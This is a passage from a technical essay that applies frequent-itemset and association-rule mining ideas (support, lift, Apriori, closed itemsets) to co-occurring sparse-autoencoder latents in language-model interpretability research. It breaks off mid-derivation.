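# What frequent itemset and pattern mining research offers mechanistic interpretability

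## What pattern mining and mechanistic interpretability each look for

Pattern mining is the branch of data mining that searches large tables for things that occur together, such as goods in a shopping basket or gene variants in patients with the same disease. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into pieces small enough to understand. Both fields search through far more candidates than anyone could read, and many of the results are repetitive or accidental. Data miners have worked on thinning out their results since the 1990s, when their programs began to return millions of patterns, a problem they call the pattern explosion. Interpretability researchers began to get comparable numbers of results around 2024.

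### Counting baskets

The founding example of pattern mining is supermarket shopping. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (1993), Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami at IBM gave an algorithm for finding rules that link some items to others in a database of customer transactions. Each transaction consists of the items one customer bought on one visit. They tried the algorithm on sales data from a large retailing company. Five invented transactions are enough to show what such an algorithm counts.

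| Basket | Bread | Milk | Butter | Jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | – | – |
| 4 | yes | – | yes | – |
| 5 | – | yes | – | – |

Each row is a transaction, and each column is an item, a yes/no property of the row. An itemset is any set of items, such as {bread, milk}. An association rule, written X → Y, links two itemsets that share no items and means roughly that transactions with X tend to have Y as well.

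The support of an itemset is the number or share of transactions that contain it. Bread and milk are each in four of the five baskets, so each has support 0.8. Three baskets contain both, so {bread, milk} has support 0.6.

The confidence of a rule X → Y is the share of transactions containing X that also contain Y. Three of the four baskets with bread also have milk, so bread → milk has a confidence of 0.75. Reversing a rule can change its confidence. Every basket with jam has butter, but only two of the three baskets with butter have jam.

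Lift measures how many times more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent:

lift(X, Y) = support(X and Y) / (support(X) × support(Y))

The lift of bread and milk is 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.94. A lift of 1 means that two items occur independently, and a lift below 1 means that they occur together less often than independent items would.

| Rule | Support | Confidence | Lift |
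|---|---|---|---|
| bread → milk | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| butter → bread | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| jam → butter | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| butter → jam | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

In the traditional procedure, the user sets a minimum support and a minimum confidence and keeps every rule that meets both. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the user keeps bread → milk and discards jam → butter, even though jam and butter are the most strongly linked pair in the table. Bread and milk are slightly negatively associated, since milk is in 80% of all baskets but only 75% of the baskets with bread.

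The bread and milk columns are a five-row version of an example from *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017), in which two items are each missing from exactly one row, but not the same row. With n rows, the lift of such a pair is 1 − 1/(n − 1)², which is always below 1. Two items can have high support and confidence just because each is common. In a table of 1,000 rows, this pair has a support of 99.8% and a confidence of 99.9%, even though the dependence is very slightly negative.

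This also happens outside toy tables. Hämäläinen and Webb report that on Covtype, a well-known benchmark dataset, the top 197,183,686 rules by minimum support and confidence were all negative dependencies. They cite a suggestion that the pattern explosion consists largely of such spurious rules, which crowd out the rest.

Lift fixes that fault but introduces another, because a single row can be enough to give a rule the highest possible lift. In the tutorial's imaginary database of 1,000 patients, only one takes pine bark extract, and that patient has no heart disease. The rule "pine bark extract → no heart disease" therefore has a lift of 1.43, the highest possible in that database for any rule about the absence of heart disease. The problem is worse for rarer items. If two items each occur only once in a million rows, and in the same row, their lift is a million.

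The same database shows why miners look for sets of more than two items. The rate of heart disease is 30% with or without stress and very slightly below average among women, but it is 38.5% among women under stress. A search limited to single factors would find nothing worth reporting about stress or sex.

### Activations, latents and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The units that produce these numbers in certain layers are called neurons. Trying to work out what each neuron stands for mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue,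 HTTP requests and Korean text.

One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A feature here is a property of the text or of the model's state, such as "this is Korean". If we draw the joint activation of two neurons as an arrow on a flat sheet, three features can share the sheet with their arrows 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, the arrow's direction shows which, but all three at equal strength would cancel out. So superposition works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one token. This sparsity also gives researchers some hope of separating the features.

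The usual tool for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps. An encoder takes the activation vector x for one token and computes a number fᵢ for every entry in the dictionary, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each number by that entry's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant b:

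x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In the basic version, training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term grows when the reconstruction x̂ is poor, and the second grows when many entries are active. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. Newer designs control the number of active entries more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes each entry that falls below its own learned threshold.

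Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent, and it fires on a token when its value is above zero. Many papers also call these entries "features". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) prefer "latent" in *Gemma Scope 2*, to distinguish what the autoencoder learned from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers check whether a latent captures a feature by looking for the inputs on which it fires most strongly, or by changing its value inside the model.

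Dictionaries grew quickly. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a single layer of 512 neurons. A year later, at OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first released in May 2024, went up to 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. These sizes are somewhat misleading because some latents die during training, meaning they stop firing altogether. By Gao and colleagues' count, only 12 million of Anthropic's 34 million latents were still alive, compared with 93% of their own 16 million, or about 15 million.

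Later releases have aimed for coverage instead. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) published Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders for the whole Gemma 3 family of open models. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of five models, with between 16,000 and a million latents each and a target of 10 to 150 latents firing per token. With a million latents and 50 firing per token, the average latent fires on one token in 20,000. An item that infrequent would be rare in a shop's sales data too, so the warning about lift applies fully to these latents.

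Latents are candidate parts of a mechanism, which researchers describe as a circuit, a subgraph of a model's components and connections that they credit with carrying out a task. A circuit's apparent size depends on what counts as a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 234 components in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, if the units are coarse blocks, and 239,616 if they are neurons. The paper also builds circuits from SAE latents by running the model on a clean input and a corrupted version of it, then scoring each latent's contribution to the difference. Between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example had nonzero scores.

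*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) analyzes one prompt at a time. It replaces part of the model with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. It then draws a graph of which features influence which others on that prompt. These attribution graphs revealed mechanisms for multi-step reasoning and planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, several groups have since built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the findings.

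### The two fields side by side

Much of the vocabulary now lines up.

| Pattern mining | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Transaction (one basket) | Token, or a longer stretch such as a sentence or prompt |
| Item (milk) | A latent that fires |
| Itemset (bread and milk) | A group of latents that fire together |
| Frequent subgraph (a piece that recurs across many graphs) | Circuit |

The token is the natural row because researchers train language-model SAEs on the activations of individual tokens, as *Latent Terms* (2026) notes. A sentence or a whole prompt can also be a row if a latent counts as present whenever it fires on any token in it.

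Pattern mining's measures apply to interpretability as well as its terms do, and interpretability researchers already use some of them under other names. Confidence, for example, is called precision in work on classifiers. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent-like unit from earlier work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method rated the explanation "fires on the word *stop*" highly. The rule "the unit fires → the word is *stop*" has a confidence near 1, but "the word is *stop* → the unit fires" has a low confidence, because the unit doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The score depended heavily on the first rule's confidence and mostly failed to reflect the second's. Gao and colleagues add that this kind of mistake gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

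The last row of the table, which compares frequent subgraphs with circuits, is the weakest match. A subgraph is frequent if it recurs in many graphs, regardless of what it does, whereas a circuit is defined by what it does, and the evidence for it may come from a single prompt. How often a circuit recurs isn't part of its definition, so it has to be counted separately.

### Where the comparison strains

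A shop's items exist before anyone draws up the table, but latents are produced by a training run, and the researcher decides beforehand how many there will be. The experiments in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) needed a separate SAE for each combination of model, layer and dictionary size. *SharedSAE* (2026), which proposes one dictionary for several models, describes separate training for each model as current practice. So a pattern among latents might reflect the language model or the autoencoder. The autoencoder's design can even affect what the rows contain. A customer may buy any number of goods, but a TopK autoencoder allows only k latents per token, so including one latent in a row excludes another.

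Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found real structure either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its entries densely over the space of possible activations, yet reveal no structure. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are really made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

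A yes/no table discards the strength of each activation, just as the classic basket table discards whether a customer bought one carton of milk or twelve. TopK and JumpReLU designs help somewhat, because they largely separate the decision about which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly. Results still depend heavily on the threshold for counting a latent as firing. When Gao and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity, simple word-pattern explanations covered over 1.5 times as large a share of the firings in TopK models as in the older kind, with only slightly lower precision. They read this as evidence that the older kind has more spurious weak firings. They also found that yes/no scoring gave misleadingly good results for autoencoders in which a quarter of all latents fire on every token, since a latent that fires nearly everywhere is trivial to "explain",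 the same problem that common items such as bread and milk cause in basket data.

An interpretability researcher can run the model on as much new text as the computing budget allows, or have the model write the text, whereas a retailer can't rerun last year with different customers. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from public datasets, generated the models' replies, and trained on those. Researchers can therefore test a pattern found in one batch of text on a fresh batch the same afternoon. But a pattern's support then depends on the text the researcher chooses as well as on the model. A latent for Korean text is common in a Korean corpus and almost absent from an English one. More data also doesn't remove the need for careful statistics. Hämäläinen and Webb warn that p-values in large datasets tend to be so small that conventional thresholds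 let too many patterns through, which is a separate problem from testing many patterns at once.

The largest difference is that interpretability researchers can easily intervene on the model they study. Shopping-basket data can show that customers often buy jam and butter together, but finding out whether selling more jam increases butter sales would take an experiment in the shop. In a language model, researchers can ablate a latent (set it to zero or to its average value), or increase or decrease it, and check whether the output changes.

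Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of what this adds. Asked for the color of grass, a model answered "Green", and two transcoder features fired on the same token of the prompt. Both had fired most strongly on similar texts about the color green, and both promoted green-related words in the output. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature fed into features for hexadecimal color codes, so the researchers wrote a new prompt asking for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second feature on that prompt changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue).

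They then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features, with one feature in each group that changed the model's answer when inhibited, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On their scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5. Given only the texts on which each feature fired most strongly, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding a list of the features downstream of each candidate, ranked by connection strength and by how often the two fire together, improved the score to 0.381. So co-occurrence counts were somewhat useful when combined with connection strengths. But ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic chose them because the usual descriptions looked alike, which would make those descriptions seem less informative than they are for an ordinary feature.

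## Turning activations into a table and counting the candidates

Counting which latents fire together requires a table of yes/no entries, but an SAE produces a set of numbers for each token. To build the table, a researcher has to decide how high a latent's value must be to count as firing, and how much text goes into one row. Both decisions can change which latents look associated, and the amount of text per row also has a large effect on how many combinations a program must count.

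### When a latent counts as firing

The simplest rule counts every value above zero as a firing. This includes many weak firings that may be noise, so several studies use a higher threshold. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom ignored values below 1.5 when they studied co-occurring latents in GPT-2 Small in 2024. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) pools the positive values of all latents in an SAE and uses their median as the threshold. This removes about half of all firings, but the share varies by latent. If one latent's values run from 1 to 3 and another's from 10 to 50, a shared threshold of 5 removes the first latent from the table and keeps every firing of the second.

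*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) avoids this by giving each latent its own threshold, set at a percentile of that latent's activations. But a latent whose firings are mostly noise still keeps a fixed share of them. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies models trained on single-cell gene data, instead ranks the latents at each position by activation strength and counts the top 32 as active.

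In *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2015) ran an early test of how much it matters to discard the strength of each activation. They took 4,096 activations for each small patch of a photograph from a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard image-recognition network of the time. They kept only the largest activations, with or without their strengths, and used them to classify indoor scenes.

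| Activations kept per patch | Accuracy with strengths | Accuracy with yes/no values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| 20 | 56.3% | 59.2% |
| 50 | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 61.7% | 61.3% |

Using all 4,096 activations with their strengths gave 65.2% accuracy. Dropping the smaller activations therefore lowered accuracy somewhat, but ignoring the strengths of those that remained made almost no difference and sometimes helped.

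For some latents, though, the meaning depends on how strongly they fire. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a group of latents that fire on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One responds mainly to "some of" and another to "all of", and both fire on phrases in between. The phrase tends to be something like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. A yes/no table can't distinguish these cases because it records both latents as firing in each.

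### Tokens, sentences or documents

If each row of the table is a token, two latents co-occur when both activate on that token. If each row is a document, they only need to activate somewhere in the same text, so a pair can co-occur in many documents but on few or no tokens.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, 100 documents are recipes. Latent A fires on ingredients and latent B on quantities. Each fires on 100 tokens in every recipe and nowhere else, and they fire together on just one token per recipe.

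| Rows | Number of rows | With A | With B | With both | Expected if independent | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Tokens | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Tokens in recipes | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

A and B are as strongly associated as possible when counted by document, but they look independent when counted by token because two opposite tendencies cancel out. Their shared topic makes them more likely to occur together, but within a recipe, an ingredient is rarely also a quantity. A researcher who wants to know which topics go together should use the document table. A researcher who suspects that A and B jointly represent something about a single word should use the token table, and should probably also check within one kind of text.

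Rows for long documents also fill up with latents. The usual way to build a document row is max pooling, which takes each latent's highest value on any token, so a latent counts as present if it fires even once. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 64 active per token, the average latent fires on one token in 512. If all latents were equally common and fired independently, a 20-token sentence would contain about 1,260 of them, and a 512-token document about 20,700, or 63% of the dictionary. Real latents recur within a text, so the true numbers are lower. But *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) warns that pooling would typically produce very large sets, up to the entire dictionary. The paper instead compares two snippets by matching each token in one with the most similar token in the other and averaging how many latents the matched tokens share.

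Variation in document length creates associations between unrelated latents, because each is more likely to appear in a long document. Suppose half the documents are short and half are long, and two unrelated latents each appear in 10% of the short ones and 90% of the long ones. Each latent is then in half of all documents. If they are independent within each group, both appear in 1% of short documents and 81% of long ones, which is 41% overall. Their lift is 0.41 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.64, due entirely to document length.

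Two papers show ways to limit this. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compare pairs of chatbot responses and count a latent as present only if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens, so one stray firing in a long answer doesn't count. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use the sentence as their basic row and decide which latents are present in each sentence of a biology textbook. They then count a latent as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence there. This gives four tables from one set of decisions, and two latents that are linked by chapter but not by sentence probably share only a topic.

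### Neighbouring tokens

Using tokens as rows avoids the length problem, but the table then holds less independent evidence than its number of rows suggests. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so they often activate the same latents. Clarke and colleagues describe five latents in GPT-2 Small that fire mostly inside social media web addresses, on fragments one or two characters long. In a plain count, ten fragments of one long address can therefore add as much support for the group as fragments from ten different addresses.

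Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If n tokens come from documents of m tokens each, and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same document, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. With a million tokens, documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of only 0.01, that comes to about 91,000. With a correlation of 0.1, it is under 10,000.

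One fix is to keep tokens as rows and count how many different documents contribute to a pattern. Sampling one token from each document would discard nearly all the data. In the recipe example, 100 tokens activate both latents, one in each of 100 recipes. If all 100 came from a single recipe, the token lift would be the same, but the document count would fall from 100 to 1. Li and colleagues used a count of this kind, which they called coverage, to choose among their patterns. Their image patches were 128 pixels wide and 32 pixels apart, so adjacent patches shared three quarters of their area. They ranked each pattern by the number of different images it came from, to cover as many images as possible.

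### How many candidates there are

A dictionary of 32,768 latents has 536,854,528 pairs, about 5.9 trillion triples and about 48 quadrillion sets of four. The number of candidates is also very large in retail data. For one dataset with 16,470 products, *Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) reports 1.66 × 10²³ possible rules with up to five items on the left and one on the right.

Most of these combinations never occur, so a program can read the table row by row and count only the combinations it finds. A token with 64 active latents contains 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, however large the dictionary is. The SAE in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), for example, has 82,944 latents and therefore 3.4 billion possible pairs, but with 64 latents active per token, each token contains only 2,016 of them.

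Longer rows quickly lose this advantage. The 512-token document with 20,700 latents contains about 214 million pairs as a single row, compared with about one million when each token has its own row.

Counting pairs of latents on tokens is therefore manageable, but the counts are small. A million tokens with 64 active latents each contain about two billion occurrences of pairs, which is fewer than four per possible pair on average. Triples average one occurrence for every 140 possible triples. Common latents account for far more than their share of these occurrences, so many rare combinations won't appear in a sample of this size.

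Even when a search gets through the candidates quickly, it can return an enormous number of results, a problem called the pattern explosion. Every subset of a frequent itemset is also frequent, so a single frequent set of 20 latents gives 1,048,575 frequent sets, counting itself.

The marker that language models place at the start of a text is an extreme case. In most such models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the marker, so it activates the same latents every time. If it activated 64 latents, they would fire together on 10,000 rows in a collection of 10,000 texts, and any threshold up to that number would admit all of their roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets. Clarke and colleagues, who counted only pairs, had a milder version of this problem on Gemma-2-2b. The start marker produced so much co-occurrence that their procedure set a very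 high cutoff for everything else, and they had to exclude special tokens, which is an easy precaution. When ordinary text repeats, a mining algorithm can report the largest set once in place of all the subsets that occur in exactly the same rows, which is the idea behind closed itemsets.

### The Apriori algorithm

Adding an item to a set can never increase the number of rows that contain the set, so a superset is never more frequent than its subsets. This property causes the explosion, but it also makes the search faster. If a pair of latents misses the support threshold, a program can skip every larger set that includes the pair. Agrawal and Srikant (1994) built the Apriori algorithm on this property in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*.

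The paper's example has four transactions: {A, C, D}, {B, C, E}, {A, B, C, E} and {B, E}. Each transaction could also be a token, with its items as the latents that fire on it. The minimum support is two transactions.

1. Count the single latents. A appears twice, and B, C and E three times each. D appears only once, so the program drops it and never considers a set containing D again.
2. Form all six pairs of the remaining latents and count them. {A, C}, {B, C} and {C, E} appear twice and {B, E} three times. {A, B} and {A, E} appear only once and drop out.
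3. Join surviving pairs that have the same first latent. Only {B, C} and {B, E} do, which gives {B, C, E}. Its third pair, {C, E}, has also survived, so the program counts the triple and finds it in two rows.
4. Stop, because one triple isn't enough to form a set of four.

The program has counted 12 of the 31 possible sets. The check in step 3 saves more work as the sets grow. In another of Agrawal and Srikant's examples, the surviving triples are {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D}, {A, C, E} and {B, C, D}. Joining them gives two candidates, {A, B, C, D} and {A, C, D, E}. The program deletes {A, C, D, E} without counting it in the data, because {A, D, E} isn't among the surviving triples.

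Apriori reads the whole table once for each size of set, which is slow when the table is large. FP-growth avoids the repeated passes by compressing the table into a tree and building patterns from it. Rows that begin with the same frequent items share a branch of the tree. Eclat stores a list of row numbers for each item and finds the support of a set by intersecting the lists. All three return the same itemsets for the same threshold, so the choice between them affects only time and memory.

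### What a support threshold saves and what it discards

For an SAE with exactly 64 active latents per token, we can calculate in advance the maximum number of latents and pairs that can pass the threshold. The latents' frequencies add up to 64, so at most 64 / 0.01 = 6,400 latents can fire on at least 1% of tokens. Likewise, each token has 2,016 pairs of active latents, so at most 2,016 / 0.01 = 201,600 pairs can reach a support of 1%.

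| Minimum support | Latents left, at most | Pairs to count, at most | Pairs returned, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32,768 | 536,854,528 | 2,016,000 |
| 1% | 6,400 | 20,476,800 | 201,600 |
| 10% | 640 | 204,480 | 20,160 |

A threshold of 1% cuts the number of pairs to count by at least 96%, but it also removes at least 26,368 latents, or 80% of the dictionary, before the program counts any pairs. Latents fire on only 0.2% of tokens on average, so any threshold high enough to guarantee a large reduction excludes a latent that fires at the average rate.

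The problem probably gets worse as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that larger SAEs tend to contain about as many coarse latents as smaller SAEs, plus a longer tail of more specific latents. A fixed threshold keeps the coarse latents and discards most of the specific ones that the larger dictionary was meant to add.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) shows how large the loss can be even in a small dictionary. It uses 106,360 driving scenes as rows and keeps latents that fire in between 0.5% and 50% of them. These limits remove 126 of the 384 latents, 125 of them for firing too rarely. The paper excludes rare latents because correlations can't be estimated reliably from few firings, which is a sound reason. But the unusual scenes may matter most in driving, and the same goes for a language model's rare but dangerous behaviors.

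Data miners call this the "vodka and caviar problem", in which valuable associations are too infrequent to pass a support threshold. Webb discusses it in *Filtered-top-k Association Discovery*, with examples such as the occasional shopper who buys large quantities of many things for an office party or a scout camp, often at a high profit to the shop. A stronger example comes from Covtype, a dataset of 581,012 patches of forest. Only six patches have a certain forest type and an elevation between 2,890 and 3,105 meters, and all six have a soil type found in only about one patch in 361. The rule that predicts this soil type from the forest type and elevation has a lift of 360.65 and passes Webb's statistical tests, but a search with a support threshold low enough to include it would be infeasible.

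Webb instead drops the support threshold. The user chooses a measure of interest such as lift, a set of filters (for example, a statistical test) and the number of rules to return, and the program searches for the best rules that pass the filters. This suits rare latents better, but the quality of the results then depends on the filters, because ranking by lift alone favors coincidences.

### Why Covtype's most frequent rules were all negative

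A high threshold doesn't guarantee good patterns either. Covtype's top 197,183,686 rules were negative dependencies that came from the way its table codes the soil.

Each of the 40 soil types has its own yes/no column. Every patch has one predominant type, so it has a 1 in one soil column and a 0 in the other 39. Miners treat both values as items, so "not soil type 7" is an item, and nearly every row contains it. The rule with the highest support is "not type 15 → not type 7". It holds in 580,904 of the 581,009 patches without type 15, so its confidence and lift both round to 1.000.

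Yet the rule gets the direction of the association wrong. Type 7 occurs in 105 patches, all necessarily without type 15, so knowing that a patch isn't type 15 makes type 7 very slightly more likely. The same holds for any two of the 40 columns, and since the zeros can be combined into larger sets, there are vast numbers of such rules. In one of Webb's experiments, a search of Covtype returned 9,988 rules after removing redundant ones. Each had a simpler version that predicted the same outcome at least as well.

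An SAE table usually avoids this problem because only active latents count as items. If inactive latents counted too, every token would have 32,704 of them alongside its 64 active ones, and they would fill the results just as the missing soil types do. But some latents are active often enough to cause trouble anyway. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and the most frequent of these cause the same trouble as bread and milk in shopping-basket data.

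Pooling can make ordinary latents dense too. If two unrelated latents each appear in 63% of documents, the pair has a support of 40% and a confidence of 63%. Both values look high, even though the lift is 1. Support and confidence are therefore especially unreliable when each row is a document.

### What studies of co-occurring activations have found

Li and colleagues ran a full association-rule search on a neural network's activations. Their work predates SAEs, so they used the activations of individual units. Each row listed an image patch's 20 largest activations, plus a label for whether the patch came from the target category, such as cars. They used Apriori with a minimum support of 0.01% to find sets of activations that predicted the label. Patches with the same pattern tended to show the same thing, such as a cat's face or a person on a horse.

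On a standard test of object recognition, scores were 85.4% with rows of 10 activations, 87.3% with 20 and 87.6% with 30. Li and colleagues chose 20 because the search grows exponentially with row length. Even with rows of 20, many of the patterns were near-duplicates, and merging those that described the same visual concept worked better than selecting a subset.

Studies of SAE latents have mostly looked at pairs. They score each pair with a measure that adjusts for how common the two latents are, link the latents in high-scoring pairs, and look for groups in the network. Clarke and colleagues used tokens as rows and Jaccard similarity as the score, which is the number of rows with both latents divided by the number with either. In the recipe example, the score is 1 when rows are documents and about 0.005 when they are tokens. Jaccard similarity also stays low when one latent is much more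 common than the other. If a latent fires on 100 tokens and another fires on those and 9,900 more, the rule from the first to the second has a confidence of 1, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.01.

Clarke and colleagues then raised the cutoff until the largest connected group had no more than 200 latents. That keeps the groups readable, but it doesn't test whether a link could be due to chance. A group can also contain latents that have little to do with each other, because A may be linked to B and B to C without A being linked to C.

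Some of the groups were still informative. One in GPT-2 Small has eight latents, seven of which each respond to a day of the week. The eighth looks like a second Tuesday latent on its own, but comparing it with the others shows that it fires alongside any day's latent when the day's name has no space before it. This would be hard to guess from the texts on which it fires most strongly.

But co-occurrence misses latents that fire in place of one another. A group of latents in Gemma-2-2b responds to number words from "two" to "ten" but not to "one". The latent for "one" has a direction close to the direction that best identifies number words in general, but it rarely fires with the others, so no clustering of co-occurrences would have put it in the group.

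Clarke and colleagues also compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents on GPT-2 Small. In the larger SAEs, fewer pairs of latents fired together more often than they would by chance, and the groups of co-occurring latents were smaller. They suggest that such groups occur mainly in small SAEs, whose latents are too coarse to fire independently.

Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless obtained 814 clusters from an SAE with about 65,000 latents. They wanted to predict what a language model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected responses, and single latents were too narrow for that. They recorded whether each latent fired on each sample of the SAE's training text and scored every pair by normalised mutual information:

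NMI(g, h) = MI(g, h) / √(H(g) × H(h))

The mutual information MI(g, h) measures how much knowing whether latent g fired reduces uncertainty about whether h fired, and H(g) and H(h) are the uncertainties about each latent on its own. The result is 0 for independent latents and 1 if each determines the other. They kept the top 1% of pairs and applied the Leiden algorithm, which divides a network into groups with many links inside and few between them. They then dropped groups with fewer than four latents, which left the 814 clusters.

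These clusters are consistent with the finding that co-occurrence declines with size. Bhalla and colleagues used longer rows, in which latents can co-occur because they share a topic, and their cutoff keeps a fixed share of the pairs, about 1%. An SAE with 65,000 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, so the procedure would keep around 21 million links even if all the latents were independent.

Mutual information also ignores the direction of an association. Two latents that each fire in half the samples score 1 whether they always fire together or never do. This hardly matters for very rare latents, which would almost never fire together by chance anyway, but it matters more after pooling, which makes latents more common.

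The best evidence for the clusters is that Bhalla and colleagues could use the preference data to predict how much each cluster's activity would change after training, with an R² of 0.9. This suggests the clusters follow something the model learns, although totals over groups of latents could be predictable even if many individual links were accidental. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* sets its cutoff differently, keeping only links stronger than nearly all those in randomly shuffled data.

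A more direct check is to plant associations and see whether the method finds them. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* does this with whole documents as rows. It scores pairs of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the lift divided by the negative logarithm of the pair's support. The score runs from −1 for latents that never co-occur to 1 for latents that always do. The researchers added texts with known associations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to a collection of 10,000 documents. They then looked for pairs that scored above 0.8 but had dissimilar descriptions, to exclude obvious links like dogs and pets. This search found the relevant pairs even when the planted texts were a small fraction of the collection. A language model that read the whole collection found the associations unreliably.

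On 5,000 real internet comments, the same method linked latents for offensive language to latents for religion, race and gender. People still had to read the top pairs and their texts, because many candidates came from poor descriptions or from a single token that activated both latents. Counting by token would have exposed the single-token cases.

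## Removing patterns that repeat one another

Every subset of a frequent itemset is also frequent, so most of the itemsets a search returns repeat information found in others. Data miners either drop sets whose support can be worked out from the others or test whether a set adds anything beyond its parts. Both methods work well on shopping baskets. With SAE latents, small irregularities can make the exact versions of these methods fail, and training can reverse the relationships that the tests are meant to detect.

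### Closed and maximal itemsets

A frequent itemset is closed if adding any other item lowers its support, and maximal if adding any other item makes it infrequent. *Frequent item set mining* (Borgelt, 2012) explains what each type preserves. Of the five baskets used earlier, two contain bread, milk, butter and jam, one contains bread and milk, one contains bread and butter, and one contains only milk. With a minimum support of two baskets, all 15 possible itemsets are frequent, but only five are closed.

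| Closed itemset | Support | Frequent sets it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| {bread} | 4 | itself |
| {milk} | 4 | itself |
| {bread, milk} | 3 | itself |
| {bread, butter} | 3 | itself and {butter} |
| {bread, milk, butter, jam} | 2 | itself and nine others |

We can recover every support from these five sets. The support of {milk, jam}, for example, is the highest support among the closed sets that contain it, which is 2. Only the set of all four items is maximal. We can work out from it which sets are frequent, since all of its subsets are, but we get only a minimum for their supports. From it alone, we would know that at least two baskets contain bread, but not that four do.

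A single closed set could replace the start-of-text marker's 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets only if they all had exactly the same support. Suppose each of the marker's 64 latents falls just below the firing threshold in one of the 10,000 texts, a different text for each latent. A set of k latents then has a support of 10,000 − k, so adding any latent lowers the support by one. Every subset is therefore closed, and keeping only closed sets removes none of them.

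### Non-derivable itemsets

Calders and Goethals's *Mining All Non-Derivable Frequent Itemsets* drops a set if the supports of its subsets determine its own. *Closed Non-derivable Itemsets* gives an example with six rows. Item a is in five of them, c and d are in four each, and each pair of these items appears in three. These counts imply that all three items appear together in exactly two rows, so the set {a, c, d} can be dropped.

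To find the support of {a, c, d}, start with the four rows that contain c. Three of them contain a and three contain d, so at least two contain both. For an upper limit, count the rows with none of the three items. If s is the support of {a, c, d}, that number is

6 − (5 + 4 + 4) + (3 + 3 + 3) − s = 2 − s

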